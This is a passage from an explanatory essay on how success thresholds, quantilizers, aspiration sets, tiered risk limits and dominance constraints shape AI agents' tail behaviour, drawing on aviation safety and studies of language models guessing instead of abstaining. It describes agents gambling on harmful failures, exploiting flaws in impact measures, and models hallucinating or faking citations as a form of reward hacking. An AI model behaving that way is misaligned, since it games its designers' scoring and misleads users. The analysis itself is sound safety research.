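How much this objection matters depends on how the agent searches for plans. A planner that tries simple plans first and stops at the first acceptable one would inspect the car twice and finish. The 95% rule doesn't guarantee this behaviour, because it applies to the plan and not to the search that found it.

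### Trying too hard and failing badly

Yudkowsky worries about an AI over-achieving its goal, such as by covering a continent with pink cars. That AI almost never fails, and it does its damage while succeeding. A separate worry is that an AI with a 95% target may gamble, using few resources and succeeding exactly 95% of the time but burning down the garage in the other 5% of cases.

Raising the target from 95% to 99.999% leaves less room for bad failures but forces the AI to take more extreme measures to reach it. Lowering it to 80% does the reverse.

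The obvious remedy for over-achievement, penalising the use of resources, can also make gambling more likely. Suppose the designer tells the AI to meet the 95% target with as few resources as possible. The AI now has a reason to stop after two inspections and no reason to build a resource-intensive maximiser. But it also has a second objective, saving resources, which is one of the premises of the argument for gambling. If a paint job goes wrong and pouring the spoiled paint into a river takes fewer resources than taking it to a depot, the AI pours it into the river.

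A low-impact penalty, which lowers the AI's score for changing the world more than necessary, would cover both the river and the continent of cars. Arbital warns that an AI could take this too far as well, searching through strange plans to push its measured impact ever closer to zero. A search that extensive would probably find a flaw in the measure if there is one.

### Quantilizers: staying close to ordinary behaviour

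Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the search itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces her proposal with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would cause one if doing so made slightly more money.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some ordinary way of acting, such as copying people who do the same job. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of those plans at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

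Suppose the delivery robot copies human drivers, who choose among the careful, fast and reckless plans from the earlier example. It ranks plans by money saved and keeps the top 10%.

| Plan | Saving | Expected harm | Human drivers | Quantilizer, top 10% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0.01 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | 8 | 0.04 | 19.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Reckless | 10 | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

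The reckless plan ranks first but makes up only 0.1 of the top 10 percentage points, so the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time and picks the fast plan the other 99%. Expected harm is 0.07 for the human drivers, 0.54 for the quantilizer and 50 for the maximiser.

A general bound follows from how the quantilizer samples. Write $\gamma(a)$ for the probability of plan $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the lower-ranked plans can multiply the probability of any remaining plan by at most $1/q$, so for any harm $L$ that is never negative,

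$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\sum_a Q(a)L(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)L(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[L]}{q}.$$

Here the bound is 0.66, ten times the drivers' expected harm. The designer doesn't have to measure harm or even know what kinds are possible, because the inequality holds for all of them.

The quantilizer restricts the tail, because any disaster that ordinary behaviour causes with probability $\varepsilon$ has probability at most $\varepsilon/q$ under the quantilizer. The human drivers crash through recklessness once in 20,000 deliveries, and the quantilizer once in 2,000. A 95% success target on its own would allow one crash in 20. The quantilizer's expected harm also can't exceed the drivers' CVaR over their worst 10% of cases, because it changes the drivers' probabilities within the same limits as CVaR's imaginary opponent.

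But the bound is only relative to ordinary behaviour. In this example, the quantilizer's 5% CVaR is about 10.8, far above the cap of 1 that ruled out the reckless plan. If human drivers were reckless more often, the quantilizer would be too. And if the robot quantilized three successive choices separately, the factors would multiply, and a disaster could become up to 1,000 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. To keep the original bound, the robot has to sample whole plans.

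The protection also weakens as the task gets harder. If only one ordinary plan in a million achieves anything useful, $q$ must be around one in a million for the agent to succeed reliably, and the bound then permits a million times the ordinary expected harm. Arbital raises a similar concern that a quantilizer would probably fall short of long-run outcomes that are good but very improbable under the status quo.

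Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) compares quantilization with pure imitation and pure maximisation. Quantilization has the better guarantee if the demonstrations are good enough and the score overestimates how well a plan performs. If the score underestimates performance, either imitation or maximisation is best. A contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, also describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

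The method partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because a quantilizer rarely builds a maximiser if ordinary behaviour almost never includes building one. But it doesn't guarantee 95% success. If the top tenth of human drivers succeed 90% of the time, the robot also succeeds only 90% of the time.

### Aspirations and the freedom they leave

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators start from the goal instead of from ordinary behaviour. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that has to bring certain averages into an acceptable range, called an aspiration set. For example, an agent that has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each has no reason to buy an eleventh.

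The agent needs a model of its environment, specifically a Markov decision process in which no state can recur. The agent works as follows when it has a single quantity to control.

1. It calculates the lowest and highest average totals that it could still achieve from each state and after each action.
2. It chooses a candidate action from all those available. It can use safety criteria here, because the goal has not yet ruled anything out.
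3. If this action would make the average too high or too low, the agent pairs it with an action that errs in the other direction, and randomises between them so that the overall average is acceptable.
4. After acting, it works out the range it now has to aim for and repeats the process.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any aspiration that can be met. The tail outcomes depend on how the agent uses its freedom in the second step.

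Suppose the delivery robot must succeed exactly 97% of the time. It can follow the careful plan on half its runs and the reckless plan on the other half, or the careful plan on a third of its runs and the fast plan on the rest. Both mixtures meet the aspiration, but expected harm is 25 under the first and 0.03 under the second. The robot therefore needs the safety criteria to choose the second.

The criteria that Dima and colleagues suggest are general-purpose ones. The agent can prefer actions that make its totals less variable or that keep it close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. Another criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. For a state $s$ that isn't final, they calculate it as

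$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},$$

where $H(s,a)$ combines the randomness of the next step after action $a$ with the average disordering potential of the states that follow. A state from which the agent has many ways to cause many different futures gets a high value.

None of these criteria directly measures how severe the damage is. A robot that has crashed and can do nothing more has a disordering potential of zero, however much damage the crash did, because all final states have a value of zero. Variability reflects the damage only if the designer includes damage among the totals. Keeping the robot's behavior close to that of human drivers helps if human drivers rarely crash.

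Dima and colleagues also advise against always taking the action with the best safety score, since that would be another form of maximisation. They suggest choosing at random, with better-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, and argue that a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This reasoning is plausible when harmful actions are rare among the acceptable ones, but it is less reassuring for a robot that can fail only by crashing.

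An upper limit on success doesn't by itself rule out extreme behaviour. A robot with enormous resources could make success almost certain on 97% of its runs and deliberately fail on the other 3%. The algorithm tends to avoid this because it searches for moderate actions at each step, not because of the 97% target.

The framework can limit specific failures if the designer names them. An aspiration set can require several good events to have a probability of at least $\alpha$ and several bad ones to have a probability of at most $\beta$. For example, a designer could combine a 95% target for deliveries with a 0.1% limit on crashes, and the protection against crashes would come from that limit.

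### When a wrong answer costs no more than no answer

Evidence on trained AI systems comes mostly from tests in which language models answer questions. These tests typically award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and nothing by writing "I don't know", so guessing gives a higher average score whenever $p$ is above zero.

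Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models keep producing confident falsehoods after training meant to prevent them. Developers choose between models partly on their test scores, so they end up favouring models that guess. Of ten well-known tests they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI can fix faulty software. An agent that reports it can't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

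These tests share a weakness with success thresholds, because both treat harmless and harmful failures alike. A model guesses because the guess might be right, not because it gains by being wrong, just as the gambler in the earlier example bet everything because she might reach her target. But a threshold creates a slightly different incentive. Under a 95% success threshold, a model that already answered 96% of questions correctly would gain nothing from guessing on the other 4%, so what it did on those questions would depend on whatever else its training had rewarded.

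The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost something, and to tell the model how much. For a confidence target $t$, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>t .$$

The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 19 for 95%.

A 95% confidence target is much stricter than a 95% success threshold. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 99% chance of being right on 90 of them and a 60% chance on the other ten. If it answers all of them, its expected accuracy is 95.1%, which meets the success threshold. But under the confidence target, each of the ten uncertain answers has an expected score of $0.6-0.4\times19=-7$, so the model should abstain on all ten. The confidence target applies to each question after the model has seen it,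 much as the recursive constraint applied to the rover after its sensor reading, so high accuracy on easy questions can't make up for low confidence on hard ones.

The scoring rule still treats all wrong answers alike. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their categories don't distinguish between errors of different magnitude. Their later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts a made-up acronym with a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry. An evaluator could set a higher target for the elevator question. If a wrong answer there does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the right target is 99%, but someone has to estimate that ratio.

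### Do models respond to a stated threshold?

The 2026 article uses 4,326 factual questions to test four models that were among the strongest in late 2025. It also tests a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the instructions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every model's score.

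| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | With safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

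Smaller models barely responded to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Yet raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points with this line, and by 5.5 points without it.

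An abstention rate of over 90% can't rise much further. But in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, raising the threshold increased the rate by at most 3.4 percentage points.

The models may have lacked a good estimate of how likely they were to be right, so Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Some relied heavily on their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't completely isolate the cause.

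Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but over 93% when Moon added an instruction to keep the reply to a few words. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still removed its tendency to abstain.

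A separate program can apply the threshold instead, by comparing an estimate of the model's chance of being right with the number the user chose. In Moon's tests, it answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But this depends on good estimates. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on a harder, less familiar kind, the program answered too often at 75% and scored worse than never answering. Similarly, an agent that overestimates its chances will accept plans that don't meet a 95% success target.

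Larger models have been more sensitive to stated thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, usually abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Moon cites their finding that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but did not follow it closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

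### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that tests without a penalty for wrong answers give models and their developers a reason to attempt every question, so the main AA-Omniscience score deducts points for wrong answers.

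The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't get right.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. So a model can know a lot without having a very high rate.

The rate doesn't measure how often users see false answers. A model that gets 90% of questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly gives 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, the same number as a model that gets 50% right and answers a tenth of the rest wrongly. A model can also easily achieve a low rate by refusing to answer. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

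These figures also don't show the cause. The fall from 92% to 51% could come from how the developers scored answers in training, the examples they used, or how well each model can judge its own knowledge. A wrong answer may not be a guess in the ordinary sense, because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, models can confidently repeat a common human misconception.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate inability from incentive. It notes that Kalai and colleagues name both as contributors but don't distinguish them experimentally. It compares requests for obscure but real sources with requests that have no correct answer. The model is about equally unable to help in both cases, but an honest reply looks different in each. This comparison is close to giving an agent an impossible task and checking whether it admits that it can't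 succeed.

None of these experiments tests a success threshold directly. They set a threshold for each answer, or none at all, and they don't measure how severe the failures are. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without a 95% target, offer them both mild and harmful ways to fail, and record which they used. It would also need to vary the target, because an agent that behaves the same at 50% and 95%, as Moon's models nearly did, isn't responding to the threshold.

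## How can tail behaviour be specified separately, and should it be?

A designer who sets a 95% success target can add a second rule to guard against severe failures. Limits on expected loss, CVaR and concave utility all do this in some form. Other rules set a separate probability limit for each level of severity, compare a plan's whole range of outcomes with a benchmark, or allow more risk when the agent expects more reward.

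### Limits that tighten with severity

The most direct rule is a list of chance constraints in which worse outcomes have smaller allowances:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(L\ge d_i)\le\delta_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad d_1<d_2<\dots,\quad \delta_1>\delta_2>\dots$$

The delivery robot's success threshold already limits harm of 1 or more to 5% of runs. Suppose the designer adds that a crash, with harm 1,000, may happen on at most one run in a million. The reckless plan crashes on 50,000 runs in a million, so the robot has to drop it and take the fast plan, whose only failures are late parcels. If the robot can randomise between plans, though, it will still follow the reckless plan on one run in 50,000, which uses the whole crash allowance and raises its average saving by 0.00004.

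Aircraft certification specifies tail behaviour separately. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts the possible failures of an airliner's systems into five classes.

| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About $10^{-3}$ |
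| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries, or a death | About $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ |

The figures go back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a target of one per 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the target, $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

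The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, and the total risk depends on how many types there are. An aircraft with 200 types could meet every limit and still have twice the intended total. The robot's cap doesn't limit the total either, because it applies to each delivery. A firm that makes 10 million deliveries a year should expect up to ten crashes.

An average per flight hour could also let safe flights offset dangerous ones, as the rover's clear readings offset its rocky ones. The FAA largely prevents this by telling manufacturers to assume, in most cases, that the aircraft will encounter the conditions it is designed for, such as flying on instruments in poor visibility. A manufacturer can't excuse a system that fails in cloud by pointing out that most flights are in clear air. This has much the same effect as a recursive constraint, although the guidance lets manufacturers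 use standard probabilities for some listed conditions.

### Gambling inside a tier

Within a tier, an agent can still make its failures worse without penalty. Suppose the robot finds a shortcut plan that succeeds 95% of the time and saves 9. The other 5% of the time, the robot hits a parked car, a harm of 900. This falls just short of the crash tier, so the plan meets both limits. The robot chooses it because it saves more than the fast plan, and expected harm rises from 0.04 to 45.

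More tiers reduce this. Expected harm equals the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\int_0^\infty \Pr(L\ge x)\,dx ,$$

so each limit caps one stretch of the area. If no outcome does more than 1,000 of harm, the robot's two limits allow expected harm of up to $1{,}000\times0.05=50$, as much as the reckless plan causes. A third limit, which restricts harm of 10 or more to one run in 1,000, cuts this to $10\times0.05+990\times0.001=1.49$.

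The top tier is harder to handle because it has no upper limit on harm. If some crashes do 1,000 units of harm and others 1,000,000, the same one-in-a-million cap covers both, and the robot will use its permitted crash probability on whichever kind saves more. Aviation's written rules have the same gap, since "catastrophic" begins at two deaths and the same numerical limit applies to an accident that kills 300 people.

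Regulators of industrial hazards and floods sometimes use a continuous line instead of steps. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual form, in which the probability of more than $n$ deaths may not exceed $C/n^{\alpha}$. When $n$ increases tenfold, this limit falls by a factor of 10 if $\alpha=1$ and 100 if $\alpha=2$. By the area formula, a line with $\alpha=1$ allows up to $2.3C$ expected deaths from the stretch between 10 and 100, and another $2.3C$ from every tenfold stretch after that, so the total is unlimited unless the number of possible deaths is limited. With $\alpha=2$, each stretch adds a tenth as much as the one before.

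A continuous line removes the reward for stopping just short of a boundary, but an agent that is below the line at some level of harm still has no reason to stay there.

### Comparing the whole distribution with a benchmark

Choosing a limit for every level of harm takes a lot of judgement. A designer can instead pick a benchmark, such as the record of human drivers, and require the agent to do at least as well throughout. Write $B$ for the harm in a benchmark run. First-order stochastic dominance requires

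$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(L>d)\le\Pr(B>d)\quad\text{for every } d .$$

This amounts to a tier at every level of harm. As *Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) describes, a finite list of probability limits is enough when the benchmark has finitely many possible outcomes.

Second-order dominance is looser. For harms, Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, write the requirement as

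$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(L-\eta)^+\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(B-\eta)^+\big]\quad\text{for every }\eta ,$$

where $(L-\eta)^+$ is the amount by which harm exceeds $\eta$. If a plan meets this requirement, no risk-averse person would prefer the benchmark to it, as *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022) notes.

The two versions are far apart in the quantilizer example, where the human drivers follow the careful plan 80% of the time, the fast plan 19.9% and the reckless plan 0.1%.

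| | Human drivers | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 1.6% | 4% |
| Crash | 0.005% | 0% |
| Expected harm | 0.066 | 0.04 |

The fast plan fails the first-order test because it delivers late more often than the drivers do, and no reduction in crashes can make up for that. To pass, the robot has to follow the careful plan about 80% of the time, and it then saves almost exactly as much as the drivers do. The fast plan passes the second-order test because a reduction in large harms can offset an increase in small ones, but not the reverse.

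A robot can satisfy second-order dominance and still gamble. If it can randomise, it follows the reckless plan about once in 1,900 runs and the fast plan otherwise, so it crashes once in about 38,000 deliveries, roughly half as often as the drivers. The designer only has to find out how many crashes people cause, which is easier than deciding how many are acceptable, but the resulting limit is much looser than one in a million.

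Dominance does cap harm in the top tier. The drivers never do more than 1,000 of harm, so neither version allows the robot any chance of doing more. In practice this may be too strict. A benchmark built from past records won't contain disasters too rare to have happened yet, so the robot would have to prove it could never cause one.

The computation is manageable in some settings. Haskell and Jain show that an agent in an MDP can satisfy a second-order constraint by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the long-run shares of time it spends on each state-action pair. But their constraint covers the outcomes of individual steps, so ten bad steps in a row count the same as ten spread over a year. Outside this setting, the number of extra variables in the standard formulation grows with the square of the number of outcomes, reaching about a million for 1,000 outcomes.

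Researchers have had to weaken the requirement to make it work in language-model training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, which ranks the costs of a new model's responses, does the same for a reference model, and compares the two at each rank. The constraint adds up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower and requires the total to reach a set level, which was 10 in the experiments.

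The total leaves out ranks where the new model is worse. A model could cut costs by 11 across the lowest 95% of ranks and raise them by 1,000 across the highest 5%, and the total would be 10.45, enough to pass. Its average cost would have risen by about 40, so even an ordinary limit on the average would have ruled it out. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of lower risk holds only when such reversals vanish, and report that reversals typically approach zero as training finishes.

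Before safety training, 55% of a 3-billion-parameter model's responses were safe. Training with a limit on average cost raised this to 93%, and a version of RAD that gives weight only to the worst costs raised it to 97%. These responses were judged by the same cost model used in training. When an outside model judged responses to a separate set of harmful requests, RAD's advantage over the average limit was small. The tail-weighted version gave the less harmful response in 29% of comparisons and the more harmful one in 25%.

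### Limits that rise with expected reward

A fixed limit can be too strict when a great deal is at stake and too loose when little is. *Vulcan* illustrates this with a vehicle exploring the ocean of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. If the limit on collisions is low, the vehicle stays away from obstacles even when the best samples are beside them. If it is high, the vehicle goes near obstacles for samples that are barely better. The planner therefore lets the permitted probability of failure depend on the policy's expected reward:

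$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{failure})\le\Delta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}]\big).$$

The function $\Delta$ never falls as reward rises, and it is concave, so each further unit of reward allows no more extra risk than the one before. In a simulation, the vehicle went through a narrow gap between two obstacles only when its samples were expected to bring high reward or had already done so.

The tests mostly use limits proportional to reward, which for the delivery robot would exclude the safest plan and admit the reckless one. With $\Delta(x)=0.005x$, the failure limit is 5% for the reckless plan, which saves 10, and 4% for the fast plan, which saves 8. Both fail exactly that often, so both pass. The careful plan saves nothing, so its limit is zero, and its 1% failure rate exceeds it. A function that starts at 1% and levels off at 4% would admit the careful and fast plans and reject the reckless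 one, but only because the reckless plan fails slightly more often. If it succeeded 96% of the time, it would pass too, however much harm a crash did. Preventing that would take a separate, much smaller limit for crashes. *Vulcan* does not allow for one, because it treats every failure as a disaster that ends the mission.

Because the limit depends on the average reward, high reward on one branch can also permit risk on an unrelated low-reward branch. The planner uses a shortcut to make large problems solvable, and a side effect is to restrain this. For each sequence of safe states, it calculates the probability $p$ that the actions in that sequence would cause a failure, and requires $p/(1-p)$ to be within the limit for the expected reward of those actions. If every sequence meets this requirement, the whole policy is within its limit too. In a test game with gambling machines, the shortcut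 typically reduced the reward by a few percent of the best achievable, although the loss exceeded 6% under some limits.

A reward-dependent limit has a further weakness that fixed limits lack. If the agent overestimates the reward of a dangerous plan, the error both makes the plan more attractive and loosens the limit on it.

### One utility function or separate rules?

One objection to all of these rules is that a good enough objective would make them unnecessary. A robot that maximises savings minus expected harm chooses the fast plan without needing a threshold, tiers or a benchmark. It also has no boundary to exploit, because every extra unit of expected harm lowers its score.

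Separate limits, by contrast, distort choices near their boundaries. Suppose a new plan never delivers late but crashes 1.1 times in a million runs, giving an expected harm of 0.0011. The robot's original two limits reject this plan because it exceeds the crash cap, yet they accept the shortcut plan, whose expected harm is 45. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, make this kind of objection to limit lines based on numbers of deaths. They call such lines inconsistent, say the lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions, and recommend minimising average harm instead.

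The cap also implies strange trade-offs. Just below the cap, the robot accepts a crash that does 1,000 of harm in return for 40 of savings, but just above it no saving would be enough.

Defenders of a single objective can add that penalties often needn't be accurate. Any penalty above about 40 per crash makes the robot reject the reckless plan, so the designer doesn't have to know whether the right penalty is 1,000 or 100,000.

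But if the designer sets the penalty at 30, the robot switches to the reckless plan on every run and crashes 5% of the time. A designer who sets the crash cap ten times too high allows ten crashes per million runs instead of one. A small error in the penalty can change the agent's behaviour completely, whereas an error in the cap changes the permitted risk in proportion. Penalty errors matter more when the agent searches many plans, because it will tend to find those whose harm the designer penalises too lightly.

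Very large penalties also make learning harder. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the regret of standard methods, meaning the reward they lose compared with the best fixed choice, is often proportional to the gap between the best and worst possible scores. In a typical guarantee, average regret after $n$ trials is about this gap divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Reducing average regret to 0.1 therefore takes about 100 trials if scores run from 0 to 1, but about $10^{14}$ if a catastrophe scores minus a million.

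A limit is also easier for an outsider to check. An inspector can count crashes without knowing how much the delivery firm values a faster route, but to check a single objective, she would have to agree with the firm about the value of everything in it. Armstrong and Brigo's utility limit relies on being separate from the trader's own objective, because the trader may care only about his pay.

Neither penalties nor limits cover harms that nobody thought of. If the designer forgets that the robot could spill chemicals, no penalty or limit will apply to a spill. A broad category such as "any death" helps, and is probably easier to write as a limit than as a penalty.

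The two sides are mathematically closer than this suggests. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004) prove in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* that the Lagrange multipliers for such constraints are concave utility functions. An agent under a second-order constraint therefore behaves as if its objective also included a risk-averse utility function. The designer supplies only the benchmark, and the solution determines the function. Haskell and Jain see this as an advantage, because choosing a single utility function for a risk-averse person takes a lot of information about her.

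However, the implied penalties depend on which plans are available. The robot's crash cap corresponds to a penalty of 40 per crash because of what the reckless plan offers. Suppose a new plan crashes as often as the reckless plan but saves 100 more than the fast plan. With a penalty of 40 per crash, the expected penalty would be only 2 per run, so the robot would switch to the new plan. Under the cap, it would still crash no more than once in a million runs.

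### Treating catastrophes apart from average performance

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) argues for treating catastrophes separately in machine learning. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A system that learns from experience in the usual way would have to cause some catastrophes before it learned to avoid them.

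His model scores the agent separately on its probability of catastrophe and its total reward assuming no catastrophe. An oracle judges whether a record of the agent's observations and actions is catastrophic. It can judge imaginary records, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent is acting, it can no longer consult the oracle.

Christiano suggests training against an adversary that invents situations. The steps are roughly as follows.

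1. The adversary plays the part of the environment, and the agent responds.
2. If the judge finds the result catastrophic, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1, and the adversary is rewarded for finding it.
3. The agent may act in the real world only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

In adversarial training, an adversary deliberately looks for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. The method is only as good as the adversary, and Christiano says it has serious problems and probably can't work on its own. The judge is another weak point, because a powerful AI might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. He proposes that the judge be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

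Scoring reward only on runs without a catastrophe is similar to averaging over successful runs, which made the doubling-risk loop so dangerous. It is tolerable here because catastrophes are strictly limited. If the agent in the loop may fail only once in a million runs, its average over successful runs can't exceed $\log_2(1/0.999999)$, or about 0.0000014.

The model also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. One reply to the post objects that this is impossible if the judge looks only at outcomes, since an environment that can do anything could produce a disaster regardless of the agent's actions. Christiano's definition partly answers this objection by counting a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation we could expect it to handle. But someone then has to judge decisions, which is harder than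 counting crashes. Another reply argues that separate training may be unnecessary, because an agent that accepts human correction should know enough to avoid catastrophes anyway.

### Combining a limit with a price

Safety regulators often combine fixed limits on risk with a weighing of risk against cost. The consultancy Risktec describes a common framework with three regions. A risk above an upper limit can be justified only in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below a much lower level needs no further reduction. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk unless this is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

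For the robot, this would mean a crash cap of one in a million and a penalty of 1,000 per crash. The penalty removes the robot's reason to use up the allowance, because it exceeds the 40 that a crash saves. If the designer mistakenly sets the penalty at 30, the robot again has reason to follow the reckless plan on every run, but the cap limits it to one run in 50,000.

### Checking a one-in-a-million limit

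A limit protects people only if someone can tell whether the agent meets it. Suppose the robot completes $n$ independent trial deliveries without a crash. If its true crash rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the trials don't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that its crash rate is below one in a million, the robot needs three million deliveries without a crash. If it crashes once, it needs about 4.7 million in total. Even a robot ten times safer than required, with one crash in 10 million deliveries, has a 26% chance of crashing during the first three million.

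For a limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, the same calculation gives three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 820 years to accumulate them.

Aircraft makers therefore calculate the rates of catastrophic failures from the rates of smaller ones. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and only the loss of both in the same hour is catastrophic, the combined rate is $10^{-10}$ per hour. Testing each part to a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes only 300,000 hours. But the result depends heavily on the parts failing independently. If one in every 1,000 failures of the first part also disables the second, the combined rate is at least $10^{-8}$ per hour, ten times the limit.

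The FAA doesn't accept such calculations alone as proof. It says that data on component failures are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates, so manufacturers should err on the side of caution. Meeting the required probability is also not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. Separately, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, with narrow exceptions. An engineer can check this from the design, without three billion hours of data. A comparable rule for the robot would require an emergency brake that works independently of the planner, so that one bad plan alone can't cause a crash.

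The FAA's figures apply to failures that engineers can treat statistically, such as parts wearing out. They don't describe a system that searches for plans, and search makes estimation errors more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 plans would each crash ten times in a million runs, and the robot's model underestimates the rate tenfold for one plan in 100. About ten plans will wrongly seem to meet the cap, and a robot that trusts its model will choose one of them.

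Models are often least reliable in the tail because they are trained on few examples from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes how this can hide a violation. The average true cost, including rare, very large costs, is over the limit. A standard model that learns costs from people's comparisons produces a symmetrical distribution without the long tail, so it estimates an average below the limit and the agent wrongly appears to comply. The paper proposes changing the model to favour heavy-tailed distributions. Underestimating the tail would also distort a tiered limit or a dominance test, probably by more, because these depend more on the rare costs.

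### When no plan complies

Strict limits can also conflict with the goal. Suppose sensor faults make the robot crash on two runs in a million even when it drives carefully. The robot can meet the crash cap only by staying at home, which violates the 95% success threshold. The specification then needs a rule for which requirement takes priority.

*Vulcan* returns "no solution" in such cases, which is safe only if there is a sensible fallback. In *Vulcan*'s test game, the player can always quit without risk and collect a small reward for each remaining turn. A robot that instead tried to get as close as possible to 95% success would ignore the cap. One that learned by increasing a penalty for each unmet requirement would increase both penalties indefinitely, and its behaviour would depend on which grew faster.

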